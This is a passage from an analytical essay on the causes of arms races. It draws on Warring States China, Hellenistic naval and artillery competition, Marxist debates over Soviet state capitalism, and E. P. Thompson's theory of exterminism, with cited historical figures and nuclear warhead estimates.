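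Qin, in the far west, was slow to adapt and lost important territory to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. In 356 BC its ruler let Shang Yang, an adviser from Wei, begin reorganizing the state for war. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes the reforms. Qin registered its male population, gave the men land, and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, by one estimate nearly two-thirds of a household's output. Officials in prefectures, counties, townships and villages tracked individual households, so the court knew whom it could conscript. Soldiers who won battles received land, honors and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death.

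Few of these measures were new. Qin copied many of them from Wei and other states, and Hui quotes Lewis's judgment that Qin simply applied them more systematically. Other states copied their enemies too. In 307 BC Zhao created a separate cavalry force after learning mounted archery from the peoples to its north. A ruler who ignored a neighbor's better army risked losing the kingdom, which is the kind of pressure the coordination-failure explanation describes.

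Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power before and after Qin's reforms began.

| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wars | 161 | 95 |
| Wars per decade | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 | 51 |
| Wars that Qin started, per decade | 0.4 | 3.8 |

After the reforms, Qin started wars about ten times as often as before, and it won 47 of the 51 it started. Its rivals might have stopped it by fighting together, but they answered its 51 attacks with only eight alliances, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those. In 312 BC, for example, it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about 0.3 miles) to abandon an alliance with Qi, and then handed over only six. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance broke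 up.

The six states had a second coordination problem besides the arms race. All of them would have gained from stopping Qin, but each preferred to let the others do the fighting. Qin conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BC. Richardson's equations don't allow for one competitor absorbing all the others. The Qin dynasty lasted only until 206 BC, when rebellions destroyed it.

### How large were the armies?

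Ancient histories give enormous numbers for these wars. Qin reportedly killed 450,000 men from Zhao after the Battle of Changping in 260 BC. Historians generally think this figure is exaggerated but accept that a mass killing took place. The main narrative comes from Sima Qian, who wrote about 150 years later.

Hui reports that Qin raised 600,000 soldiers from its own people to invade Chu in the 220s BC, and takes this as a sign of Qin's power to mobilize. Napoleon also led about 600,000 men into Russia in 1812, but allies supplied half of them. Hui estimates that France had about 25 million people and all the Warring States together about 20 million. If Qin ruled half of those 20 million, it put 6 percent of its people into one army, while France sent 1.2 percent. Qin may have been that much better at conscription, but the comparison is also a good reason to doubt the figure of 600,000,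 as is the difficulty of feeding such an army by cart and riverboat.

The system of conscription is much better documented than the numbers. In 1975, at Shuihudi in central China, archaeologists opened the grave of a Qin official who had died around 217 BC and found legal texts written on bamboo. One rule set punishments for village heads who hid young men from the register. Archaeologists have also found that other states imposed harsh laws and organized their people for war, so Qin's rivals were probably more like it than later Chinese writers suggested.

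### Syracuse and the successors of Alexander

In 399 BC Dionysius I, ruler of the Greek city of Syracuse in Sicily, began preparing for war with Carthage, the North African power that held much of the island. Diodorus of Sicily, writing more than three centuries later in his *Library of History*, reports that high wages drew craftsmen from Italy, Greece and even Carthaginian territory. Dionysius gave prizes for good work and invited the best workers to dinner. Soedel and Foley (1979), in *Ancient Catapults*, call this a research and development program. He organized large teams of specialists, divided their work into manageable tasks, and aimed from the start at new weapons. The teams built warships more powerful than the trireme, the standard warship of the time, and reportedly the first catapults. When everything was ready, he declared war and soon captured Carthage's main Sicilian base.

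The program may have been less inventive than this suggests. Kingsley (1995), in *Artillery and prophecy*, disputes the claim that artillery first appeared at Syracuse in 399 BC. Diodorus's Greek most naturally means that the craftsmen built catapults "of all kinds". Kingsley infers that they already knew several types, which they reproduced and probably improved.

The largest ancient warships were built after Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, when his generals divided and fought over his empire. The Greeks named warships by number, so a trireme was a "three". The number probably refers to the rowers in each group of oars, since no ship had more than three levels of oars and several men could pull one oar. Murray (2017), in *Hellenistic and Roman republican naval warfare technology*, finds that warships grew from "threes" to "thirties" between about 400 and 250 BC, and that their bronze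 rams grew with them.

Murray argues in *The Age of Titans* (2011) that these ships were mainly for attacking ports. Kings needed fortified coastal cities, and a heavy ship could ram an enemy head-on, break through harbor barriers, and help blockade the port. According to Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Age of Titans* (2012), Murray thinks boarding and catapults were less important, and catapults useful mostly against targets on land. So the kings may have built bigger ships to overcome harbor defenses as much as to match one another's fleets.

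Demetrius, one of the most aggressive of these kings, used his ships in battle. Plutarch's *Life of Demetrius* describes a battle off Cyprus in which he used ten ships to block a narrow harbor exit, keeping 60 enemy ships inside, and defeated another 150 with 180 of his own. Later he had keels laid for 500 ships in four places. Plutarch insists that even his "fifteens" and "sixteens" were fast and effective.

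Ptolemy IV, who ruled Egypt from about 221 to 204 BC, almost certainly built the most famous giant warship, a "forty", for display rather than battle. Athenaeus, in *The Deipnosophists*, quotes an earlier description of a ship 280 cubits long, or about 420 feet, with more than 4,000 rowers, 400 other crew and at least 2,850 marines. It had two bows, two sterns and figures of animals 18 feet high. Its rowers could have manned thirteen Roman "fives", which had about 300 rowers each. Plutarch says the ship was merely for show and could move only with difficulty and danger, and Murray agrees that Ptolemy built it to display his wealth.

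But display could also have a military purpose. According to Plutarch, Lysimachus, a bitter enemy of Demetrius, once brought an army against him and asked to see his siege engines and his ships under way. Demetrius showed them to him, and Lysimachus expressed his admiration and went away. If the story is true, Demetrius may have gained more from showing his weapons than from hiding them. Ptolemy's ship is harder to explain as deterrence, since it could barely sail. It was closer to the moon race, in which governments spent heavily on prestige.

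Murray attributes the end of the giant ships to unsustainable costs and changing strategic priorities. Large ships also needed smaller ones to support them, and the Romans, who took over the Mediterranean, mostly built "fours" and "fives". What Richardson called fatigue seems to have stopped this race without any agreement among the kings.

### Political accumulation

Marxist historians don't usually claim that war began with capitalism. Robert Brenner, who studied how capitalism grew out of feudalism, attributed the constant fighting among medieval lords to what he called political accumulation. Most medieval peasants held enough land to feed themselves, and lords took part of their harvest by force or legal right. Neither group had to sell goods more cheaply than its competitors to survive, so neither had much reason to keep improving its methods. A lord who wanted a larger income could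 take more from his peasants or seize land and peasants from someone else, and both required armed men. Benno Teschke's *The Myth of 1648* (2003) extended the argument to monarchs, arguing that they fought over territory because they treated it as a source of revenue.

A small example shows how this could produce an arms race. Two lords each collect 10 sacks of grain a year from each of 100 households, or 1,000 sacks in total. The first spends 100 sacks a year on soldiers and captures 20 of the second lord's households, which give him another 200 sacks a year. But if the second lord hires the same number of soldiers in time, neither captures anything, and each has 900 sacks instead of 1,000. The lords want each other's land because of the property system, and both keep hiring soldiers who gain them nothing because neither trusts the other.

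Brenner and Teschke were writing about Europe, but part of their account fits China well. In 27 of the 95 wars after 356 BC, the six states that Qin eventually conquered attacked one another, although states that cared only about safety should have concentrated on Qin. Hui thinks the six were mostly after short-term gains. In 279 BC Zhao made peace with Qin while Qin seized the western half of Chu. This looks more like a pursuit of land and taxpayers than a response to fear. Fear could still have played a part, since a ruler who let a neighbor take all the weak states would soon have faced a stronger enemy.

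The Marxist claim that improving production was a poor route to wealth fits the Warring States less well, because Chinese rulers deliberately promoted farming. Sima Qian writes that the state of Han sent an engineer to persuade Qin to dig a huge irrigation canal, hoping the work would exhaust it. Qin discovered the plot but finished the canal and became richer. A Marxist could answer that this improvement came from a state trying to pay for war, not from private producers competing to cut their costs.

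Anyone who accepts political accumulation can no longer claim that dangerous arming happens only under capitalism. They can still argue that lords, kings and capitalists each have their own reasons to arm, and that a society without any of them would have no reason to. Ancient history can't refute this, because every large ancient state had a ruling group that lived on taxes or rents. The argument over state capitalism is partly about whether Soviet officials were such a group too.

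### Did private profit play a part?

Warring States China and the Hellenistic world both had markets. Chinese merchants could become rich and powerful, and one of them, Lü Buwei, became chief minister of Qin. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* notes that trade intensified as the armies grew. Greek engineers also sold their skills. Vitruvius writes in *On Architecture* that the city of Rhodes paid an annual salary to an architect named Diognetus, then gave it instead to a visitor named Callias, who had shown them a model of a crane that could lift a siege tower over a wall. When Demetrius arrived with a tower 135 feet high, Callias admitted that his machine would not work at that size, and the city had to beg Diognetus for help.

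So the desire for private gain and plunder were both present, but neither amounts to competition between private firms. Dionysius, Demetrius and the kings of Qin decided what to build, and no arms company pressed them to build it. Qin also made many weapons in state workshops. Halberds found near the First Emperor's tomb carry the names of the officials and workers responsible for them, so inspectors could trace a bad blade back to them.

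Private profit had a much larger role in war in early modern Europe than in Warring States China. Hui argues that France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries from military entrepreneurs, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices instead of building up their own administrations. The mercenaries were expensive and unreliable, both governments were constantly close to bankruptcy, and neither could decisively defeat the other. In China, where rulers conscripted and taxed their own people directly, one state conquered all the rest. This complicates the claim that the profit motive makes military competition worse, because the private business of war seems to have weakened the European states that relied on it.

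This is only one comparison, though, between systems two thousand years apart that differed in many other ways. Hui also points to a counterexample in Britain, which by the eighteenth century could borrow so much from its own wealthy population that it could pay other countries to fight Napoleon.

### Slow innovation and thin records

The ancient evidence is weakest on whether non-capitalist states would sustain a race driven by research. Ancient weapons improved slowly. Warships took about 150 years to grow from "threes" to "thirties", while the Soviet Union went from its first atomic bomb to a layer-cake hydrogen bomb in four. Most ancient changes also involved using more of something familiar, such as rowers, timber or conscripts.

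There was some real research. Weapons and Warfare's *Military Technology* credits Philip II of Macedon, Alexander's father, with introducing the torsion catapult, powered by twisted cords, in the 340s BC. Engineers trained students who went on to build siege machines of their own. Philo of Byzantium, who wrote in the third century BC, reports that ambitious kings in Alexandria paid engineers to experiment with catapults. They found that the right size for the whole machine depended on the diameter of the hole that held the cords, and worked out a rule:

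D = 1.1 × ∛(100m)

Here m is the weight of the stone in minas (a mina is a little under half a kilogram) and D is the diameter of the hole in dactyls, or finger-widths of about 2 centimeters. A 10-mina stone needs a hole of 11 dactyls, and an 80-mina stone needs one of 22. A machine with a hole twice as wide can therefore throw a stone eight times as heavy. To find this out, the engineers needed a king's continued funding to test many machines.

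It is hard to tell how much of this work was a response to rivals. Murray does not know the basic dimensions of most ships larger than "fives", and historians have no minutes or letters like those that show why Stalin wanted a bomb. Kings competed for cities and some funded engineers, but no surviving record seems to show a king hurrying a project for fear that a rival's engineers would finish first.

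## The reply that Soviet racing was capitalism in another form

Many Marxists accept that kings armed against one another long before capitalism, but deny that the Soviet Union is another example of a non-capitalist state in an arms race. According to their theory of state capitalism, the Soviet state was one large capitalist that exploited its workers and competed with foreign rivals much as companies do. If the theory is right, the Soviet bomb and missiles are not evidence about non-capitalist states.

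The best-known version is by Tony Cliff, a follower of Leon Trotsky. Trotsky had taught that the Soviet Union was still a workers' state because the revolution had abolished private ownership of industry, even though a privileged bureaucracy had taken over the state. According to *What was the USSR?* (1997), a study in the British communist journal *Aufheben*, the Trotskyist leadership sent Cliff to Britain to head off support for the idea that the Soviet Union was capitalist, but he ended up adopting it.

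### Cliff's argument

Cliff started from what Marx called the law of value. In a market economy, no one plans how many people make shoes. If too few do, the price of shoes rises, shoemaking becomes more profitable, and money and workers move into it until supply catches up. Marx thought prices ultimately depended on how much labor society needed to make each product. A shoemaker who takes twice as long as everyone else can't charge twice as much, so slow producers must speed up or close. Exchange between independent producers therefore determines what a society makes and how it divides its labor.

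Cliff (1948), in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*, argued that the whole Soviet economy worked like one big factory run by its owner's orders, with a steel mill and the tractor plant it supplied as two of its departments. A shortage of shoes might raise their price, at least on the black market, but the higher price did not bring more workers into shoemaking, because the plan decided where people worked. Planners used prices mainly to keep track of costs. A pharaoh dividing slaves between farms and pyramids could manage without prices only because his economy was simpler. Soviet workers could not really sell their labor, since they had only one possible employer. Cliff concluded that the law of value did not govern the Soviet economy considered by itself.

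Others who reached this conclusion decided that the Soviet Union was not capitalist. Cliff instead asked why the planners chose as they did. A car manufacturer can tell every worker what to do but can't ignore how quickly its competitors are improving. Cliff thought Stalin was in the same position, because the strength of the capitalist powers forced him to take resources from consumers and put them into heavy industry.

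Marxists measure this kind of pressure by the rate of exploitation, which is the labor that workers do for others divided by the labor that supplies their own needs. Suppose a country's workers put in 100 hours, 60 producing what they consume and 40 producing machinery, weapons and goods for their rulers. The rate of exploitation is 40/60, or about 67 percent. If a foreign threat leads the rulers to demand ten more hours of weapons, and nobody works longer, the workers have to live on 50 hours' output and the rate rises to 100 percent. A company threatened by cheap imports may take more from its workers in the same way. Cliff therefore thought that military competition would have the same effect on the Soviet economy as commercial competition.

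He also explained why the Soviet Union competed mainly with weapons. Its industry was too backward to flood foreign markets, and its state monopoly of foreign trade, which only military force could break, kept foreign goods out of the Soviet market.

The Soviet state still seemed to differ from a capitalist in what it wanted. It doesn't matter to a company whether it earns its money from shoes or cannon, but the Soviet government wanted tanks and aircraft. In Marx's terms, it wanted use values (things valued for what they do) rather than exchange values (things valued for what they will fetch). Cliff replied that the tanks were only a means of winning a competition. He added that capitalist states behave the same way. The German arms maker Krupp cared only about profit, but the government that bought its guns wanted the weapons themselves.

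Barker's *Theories of Russia* supports Cliff with figures for Soviet iron and steel in the 1930s. Munitions took 21.8 percent of all iron and steel in 1932 and 29.2 percent in 1938. Munitions plants' share of the iron and steel used to build machinery factories rose from nearly half to 94.3 percent by 1938. Barker took these figures from a later book by Cliff, so they aren't independent support. Weapons also use a lot of steel, so the figures would overstate the military burden on the whole economy. Harrison estimated that all defense spending in 1937 was 6 percent of national output.

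Still, the figures suggest that preparation for war was affecting investment well before the war. Stalin gave much the same reason for rapid industrialization when he said that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced ones and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it or they crush us." But governments of every kind build arms factories when they expect a war, so the steel figures are evidence of military pressure but don't show that the pressure was capitalist.

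### A worker-owned General Motors

Ernest Mandel (1969), a Belgian economist who defended Trotsky's view, attacked the theory in a pamphlet. He asked readers to imagine that the workers of General Motors had taken over the company, stopped selling cars to outsiders and begun making what they themselves needed. The capitalists around them might attack, or lure workers away with a higher standard of living. The company would therefore have to make weapons and keep up with foreign technology, whether the workers ran it democratically or a gang of foremen and engineers had seized power. But it would not be producing for sale, so Mandel saw no reason to call it capitalist. He also argued that Rome and Carthage had competed without being capitalist, and that Soviet trade with the advanced capitalist countries, at about 1 percent of output, was too small to govern the Soviet economy.

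Chris Harman, a member of Cliff's organization, replied in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel* (1969) that Rome's rivalry with Carthage was not capitalist because it did not continually change how Romans worked. Capitalist competition forces each producer to keep reorganizing production to match the others.

Harman thought the Soviet Union first met this condition in 1928. Foreign powers had threatened it before then, but wages, peasants' consumption and the balance between heavy and light industry had depended on pressure from groups at home. With the first five-year plan, the state cut wages, introduced piecework, ended the trade unions' independence and greatly expanded the labor camps. It also forced tens of millions of peasant farms into collectives. Harman's condition is a better criterion than a foreign threat alone, because historians can check whether and when working life changed.

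Harman also found a contradiction in Mandel's account. Mandel had written that Soviet officials were under no economic compulsion to maximize output, but also that a planned economy had an "inner logic" that called for maximizing it. Harman replied that plans have no needs of their own, and that foreign rivalry could explain the demand for hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel, while officials' privileges could not. This is a strong argument that rivalry drove Soviet growth. But Mandel's General Motors would be under the same pressure, and Harman's reply doesn't show why responding to that pressure would make the workers capitalists.

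### The dispute over the collapse

By 1990 communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Mandel thought events had settled the matter. In *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts*, Mandel (1990) again defined capitalism as generalized commodity production, in which firms make things independently for sale and learn only afterward whether society wanted them. Soviet officials, by contrast, allocated most resources in advance. Mandel asked where the exchange was between Soviet arms and Western goods, and called "military competition" a confusion over words.

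Harman (1990), in *Criticism which does not withstand the test of logic*, answered that this description no longer fit the West either. Giant corporations plan production internally, and so do governments preparing for war. In both cases, outside competition limits what the planners can do. A corporation that cannot make a profit overall eventually goes out of business, and a state that uses its resources too badly risks defeat.

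Mandel's best evidence was that in 70 years no Soviet arms factory had closed because foreign ones produced more cheaply. He also estimated that at least two-thirds of all Soviet enterprises did not compete with foreign ones at all. Harman pointed out that Western governments also protect their arms makers, by paying their costs plus a profit. That is a fair reply about arms factories but not about civilian ones. In a market, a bad shoe factory can go out of business within a few years. Military competition might harm a country that has too many bad factories, but perhaps only after decades, and the harm wouldn't fall on the shoe factory in particular. Military pressure therefore disciplines producers much less tightly than the market competition Marx described.

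The two men also disagreed about economic crises. In a capitalist slump, goods pile up because nobody can afford them, whereas Soviet shops were empty. Harman thought both problems came from investing more than the economy could support. Planners began too many projects, materials and labor ran short, and the government froze some projects and cut consumer goods. He had good evidence that growth was less smooth than Mandel claimed. Between 1966 and 1974, for example, Soviet growth rates in the fastest and slowest years differed by an average of 130 percent. But Kornai's account of soft budgets and investment hunger also explains the shortages, without assuming that the planners were capitalists.

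Harman's most vivid example was Warsaw, where the shops were nearly empty in 1989 but by 1990 were full of goods that working people couldn't afford. He considered this the same crisis in a new form. But the Polish government had freed most prices in between, so the change could just as well suggest that one economic system had replaced another.

Mandel also asked how anyone could restore capitalism in countries that were already capitalist, and whether North and South Korea really had the same kind of society. Harman called the change a "step sidewards" from one way of organizing exploitation to another. State appointees still ran at least 80 percent of industry in Hungary and Poland, and members of the old elite had received most of the privatized property. He challenged Mandel to say exactly when the counter-revolution had taken place.

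Harman was writing before the Soviet Union dissolved and Russia sold off most of its industry. Many former officials profited from these sales, as he would have expected. But they now owned the companies, which no Soviet minister had. If that difference doesn't matter, then "capitalism" means something much broader in Cliff's theory than in the profit-motive explanation. Cliff's followers could then say that capitalism drove the Soviet arms race, but they would also concede that the race went on without private profit and that state ownership did not stop it.

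### Doubts and a Maoist alternative

Kidron, one of the theory's leading supporters, came to think it was too limited. In *Two Insights Don't Make a Theory* (1977), he praised Cliff's analysis as a profound insight but said it was "never a general theory". Cliff had compared the Soviet Union with the West, found the same features in both, and inferred that both were capitalist. Kidron objected that this method could classify one part of the world but could not explain how the whole was changing.

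Kidron thought private capitalism was giving way everywhere to a system in which each state acted as a single national capital. In his account, the only laws these states shared were the ones they agreed among themselves, and no power could enforce those agreements. Someone who blamed arms races on coordination failure could have described the situation in almost the same way.

Kidron also changed his mind about military spending. He had helped develop the theory that it sustained the long boom after the Second World War by using up capital that would otherwise have driven down the rate of profit. By 1977 he thought military spending must have held growth back. The change affects how well capitalism explains the arms race. If military spending kept the economy profitable, capitalists as a group had a reason to want the race even without a serious enemy. But if it held growth back, as Kidron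 came to think, fear of rivals is a more likely reason for continuing to pay for it.

Chinese communists had their own version of the claim, in which capitalism returned to the Soviet Union when Khrushchev and his allies took over after Stalin's death. Charles Bettelheim, a French economist sympathetic to Mao, developed a more elaborate theory, in which market relations had come to predominate inside the Soviet economy. Barker contrasts this with Cliff's view that the source of capitalism lay outside that economy, and considers Bettelheim wrong on the facts.

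The official Chinese version does little to support the profit-motive explanation. If the Soviet Union was socialist until Stalin died in 1953, then a socialist state built the atomic bomb tested in 1949. Accusing the Soviet Union of capitalism also suited China's leaders in their quarrel with Moscow.

Soviet society may have been neither capitalist nor socialist. Daniels (1985) reports that three Hungarian dissidents described it as a unique system based on class rule by a bureaucracy. If so, the Soviet record would still show that a state can race without private profit, but would be weaker evidence about how a socialist society would behave.

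### The Soviet Union in a capitalist world

World-systems theorists regard capitalism as a single world economy to which states belong whatever their internal arrangements, so they do not need to show that Soviet factories were capitalist. Wallerstein, the American sociologist who did most to develop the theory, treats the absence of a political authority ruling the whole economy as one of its defining features. Its political structure is a system of formally independent states that constrain one another in practice.

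Christopher Chase-Dunn, another American sociologist, applied the theory to communist countries in *Socialist States in the World-System* (1982), a collection he edited. In *The Soviet Union, China and the World-System* (1995), he recalled arguing that the Russian revolution was meant to create a separate system but never really escaped the capitalist one. To survive as a state, the Soviet Union had to build up its military strength and negotiate with the great powers. Other Marxists in the collection, Albert Szymanski and Vicente Navarro, thought the socialist countries were largely separate systems. Chase-Dunn's *Global Formation* (1989) treats war, diplomacy and production for the market as interdependent forms of competition, so a state could take part in capitalist competition even if it sold very little abroad.

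Cliff and Chase-Dunn both blamed outside pressure. Cliff believed that this pressure turned Soviet officials into a capitalist class at the end of the 1920s, so his theory depends on what happened inside Soviet factories. Chase-Dunn's argument requires only that the Soviet Union had to exist among armed states in a capitalist world economy.

Counting every modern state as part of the capitalist world economy makes Chase-Dunn's view easier to defend but harder to test, because it leaves no modern state outside that economy for comparison. Earlier states, such as those of Warring States China, also armed against one another with no authority above them. World-systems theorists therefore have to show what capitalism adds to the danger already created by rival states.

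### What could count against the theory?

If arming against a rival is enough to make a state capitalist, then by definition no socialist state can take part in an arms race. Even the rivalry between the Soviet Union and China can't refute the theory, because Harman and Barker both count it as competition between two state capitalist powers.

Harman's 1969 criterion, that rivalry is capitalist only when it keeps transforming production, makes the theory less circular because historians can look for that transformation, and some evidence fits. According to Harman, machinery and other capital grew faster on Soviet farms than in industry between 1971 and 1980, but farms fell behind again after relations with the United States worsened. In 1969 Soviet officials had also blamed the international situation for a shortfall in farm investment. But any government that feared its rivals might move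 money from farms to weapons.

The criterion may also be too broad, since Qin repeatedly reorganized its farmers for war more than two thousand years ago. Harman could reply that Qin did not keep changing its methods of production as modern industry does. That reply would limit the theory to industrial societies, but it would not distinguish capitalist industry from an industrial economy arming for some other reason.

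The timing of the Soviet transformation also poses a problem for this reply. The country had been under threat since 1917, but Stalin imposed crash industrialization only at the end of the 1920s. Harman acknowledges that the response was not automatic, and that many officials around Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, resisted it. The policy therefore depended on who won a political struggle in Moscow as well as on foreign pressure.

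Gorbachev's cuts are a problem for the strongest form of the theory. A company that lets its competitors pull ahead risks bankruptcy, but nobody invaded the Soviet Union when he reduced its forces. A defender could answer that the economic crisis forced him to change course, and that the Soviet state collapsed three years later. But a theory in which competition explains both the arms build-up and the cuts needs to predict when each will happen.

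Cliff made a concession that separates the effects of rivalry from those of ownership. He wrote that if Stalin's officials ruled the entire world, they could go on exploiting everybody, but their system would be free of the law of value. Bukharin had reached the same conclusion about a single worldwide state trust, which he thought would resemble a slave economy without a slave market. Neither man expected this to happen.

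In this imagined world the same officials would control the same factories and exploit the same workers, but there would be no foreign rivals and so no pressure to keep up with them. The cause of the Soviet race in Cliff's theory is therefore almost exactly the same as in the coordination-failure explanation: the existence of several armed powers with no authority above them. The table compares the predictions of the two explanations.

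| Who controls industry | Number of states | State capitalism | Coordination failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private owners | Several | Arms race | Arms race likely |
| State officials | Several | Arms race | Arms race likely |
| State officials | One | No arms race | No arms race |
| Workers, democratically | Several | No arms race | Arms race possible |

The clear disagreement is about what would happen in a world of several workers' democracies. Barker argues that workers who controlled production would not condemn themselves to misery for the sake of accumulation. But they might still do so out of fear if they distrusted the workers of a neighbouring country. As long as some capitalist states remained, even Mandel's democratic General Motors would have to arm. Cliff's followers hoped that revolution would spread until nobody was left to fear, but no group of workers' democracies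 has ever existed to test this.

The two explanations can also lead to similar remedies. Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, warned that the system of competing states might be "a luxury which humanity cannot afford", and someone with no objection to private companies could agree.

### Who pays, and why the rivalry lasts

Cliff's theory is more useful for explaining what happens inside the rival countries. Richardson's equations and the prisoner's dilemma treat a country as one person who makes the decisions and lives with the consequences. In the Soviet Union, a few people made decisions that caused hardship for others. The famine of 1932–33 killed more than 5 million people by Harman's figure, mostly in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and in the worst years the state still exported grain to pay for imported machinery. The security dilemma can explain why Stalin wanted machinery and,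 later, a bomb, but not why so much of the hardship fell on peasants and prisoners.

The link between rivalry and exploitation seems to have been weaker in later decades. Mandel observed that Soviet managers nearly always gave in to wage demands, because no competitor forced them to get the most out of their workers. If so, they were making these concessions during some of the most expensive years of the missile race. In reply, Harman cited a Soviet trade union official's claim that wages made up only 35 percent of national income, one of the lowest shares in the world, though he admitted the official might have been exaggerating. Both men could be right, since a government can keep wages low overall while letting individual managers avoid disputes.

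The theory also suggests one reason rivalries last. Barker compares Stalin's industrialization with what the rulers of Germany and Japan did in the nineteenth century, when stronger industrial powers threatened them. They could become agents of those powers or build their own industry by driving their people harder. Ordinary people might have been no worse off under foreign masters, but the rulers would have lost their independence and perhaps their position. Such leaders have more to lose from falling behind than most of their people do, so they may keep racing long after the population would have settled for less.

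This argument would apply to a king, a general secretary or a company's founder, whether or not we call them capitalists, as long as other people bore most of the burden.

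## E. P. Thompson's exterminism and the debate on the left

Tony Cliff and Chris Harman kept the link between capitalism and the arms race by calling the Soviet Union capitalist. The English historian E. P. Thompson accepted that the Soviet Union had no profit motive and argued that it was heading for nuclear war anyway.

Thompson, best known for *The Making of the English Working Class*, left the Communist Party in 1956 over the Soviet invasion of Hungary. He returned to peace campaigning after December 1979, when NATO decided to base new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. His pamphlet *Protest and Survive* sold 50,000 copies in less than a year, according to *‘…Two Monstrous Antagonistic Structures’* (Berger and Wicke, 2019). He set out his theory in the New Left Review essay *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980). *Exterminism and Cold War*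 (1982) reprinted the essay with replies from other writers on the left.

The essay attacked an argument that Thompson thought common among Marxists. The argument was that capitalists arm for profit and nobody in the Soviet Union profits from arms, so the West must be to blame and Soviet weapons must be defensive. Thompson asked how anyone knew this: "Can states and bureaucracies not have motives for arming?"

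### Weapons without a market

Thompson argued that weapons research in both blocs began with officials' decisions, not market demand. The state was always the customer, and in capitalist countries it also guaranteed the seller a high profit. American contractors competed less than they seemed to. Boeing had just won a $4 billion contract for 3,418 cruise missiles, and Thompson expected it to share the work with its rivals by quiet agreement.

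Research programs also had their own momentum. Weapons took so long to design that laboratories in 1980 were already working on those for 2000, regardless of what diplomats might agree in the meantime. Scientists wanted to show what their ideas could do, program managers wanted to test improvements, and each armed service wanted the latest equipment. NATO governments said the cruise missiles were a response to the Soviet SS-20, but Thompson pointed out that their development had begun before anyone had heard of the SS-20.

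Thompson's best British example was Chevaline, a £1 billion project to improve the warheads on Britain's submarine missiles. A Conservative prime minister authorized it in 1973, two Labour ones continued it in secret, and Parliament learned of it in 1980. One reported motive was "finding something for the large scientific establishment" to do at Aldermaston, the government's weapons laboratory.

"We do not need the profit motive to bring us to extermination," Thompson wrote, "although it helps." He thought ideology and bureaucratic inertia did more to drive the arms race, but he called the normal behavior of giant companies a strong contributor on the American side. Contractors hired former Pentagon staff as lobbyists and promised members of Congress investment in their districts. He cited Emma Rothschild's argument that military industries had led America's postwar growth, as cotton had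 led Britain's industrial revolution, and were now heading for decline. Companies that feared a slump had more reason to press for orders.

Thompson admitted that he had much less evidence about the Soviet side. He compared it to a badly run university whose engineering department was so powerful that it could choose the vice-chancellor, take most of the research money and pack every committee. Nobody in the department owned the university, but they all wanted the department to grow. For detail he relied on David Holloway, who had written that designers and officers became attached to each new Soviet weapon and built up pressure to produce it. Archival evidence has since supported this picture at least for the design bureaus, which fought hard for new missiles.

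### How the two blocs came to resemble each other

Thompson borrowed the term "isomorphism" from peace researchers to describe how the two blocs came to resemble each other. Generals, weapons designers and secret police on each side could justify their budgets and powers by pointing to the other side's weapons. In 1957 he had already written that a well-founded fear of American attack strengthened the Soviet "bureaucratic and military caste". By 1980 he thought rulers on both sides had come to need the rivalry, because it justified their privileges and helped them silence critics. He applied to the United States as well the saying that the Soviet Union did not have a military-industrial complex but was one.

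Thompson used the word "exterminism" for the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it toward "the extermination of multitudes". He compared it to militarism and imperialism, which have also occurred under different economic systems. In his account, exterminism required two rivals, because each side's effort to get ahead produced an equal effort from the other, but it did not require anyone to want a nuclear war. He expected a collision "within the next two decades" and thought it probable that exterminism would "reach its historical destination". He saw hope only in a popular movement in both blocs at once, which would include churches, trade unions and Soviet dissidents.

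Exterminism overlaps with the coordination-failure explanation, but the two differ about what would end a race. If mistrust is the cause, a treaty that both sides could trust should end it. Thompson thought the institutions would go on producing weapons even when the fear eased. He noted that Soviet arming seemed to speed up in the 1970s, when relations improved under détente. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how multiple warheads, which the 1972 limit on launchers did not cover, made a large Soviet build-up possible. The build-up is fairly weak evidence of institutional inertia, though, because two governments that still feared each other would have used the same loophole.

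### The warhead figures

Thompson wrote that the two superpowers had 6,500 "substantial nuclear weapons" in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, and would have about 24,000 strategic weapons by 1985. According to a footnote in the Swedish translation, *Exterminismen som civilisationens sista stadium* (1980), the figures come from cautious estimates by the writer Deborah Shapley, and some counts of all the world's nuclear weapons already exceeded 50,000. The table gives more recent estimates of each country's total, rounded from Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*.

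| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1980 | 23,400 | 30,100 |
| 2023 | 5,200 | 5,900 |

Thompson's figures are much too low as totals, since the two countries had about 20,000 warheads in 1960 and more than 53,000 in 1980. His figures make more sense as counts of strategic weapons, which are meant for long-range attacks on the enemy's homeland. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 7,000 American strategic warheads for 1960, slightly more than Thompson gave for both countries combined. Nearly all strategic weapons at the time were American. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives the United States more than 6,000 and the Soviet Union about 300.

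Thompson was right that the strategic forces were growing, and that the United States and the Soviet Union dominated the race. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the two countries built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads made since 1945. But Thompson's figures combine two arsenals that developed very differently. Between 1965 and 1980, the total American stockpile fell by about a quarter, while the Soviet one grew almost fivefold. If the institutions on both sides always pushed for more weapons, it is hard to see why the United States got rid of thousands of them in the middle of the race.

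### Was exterminism anything new?

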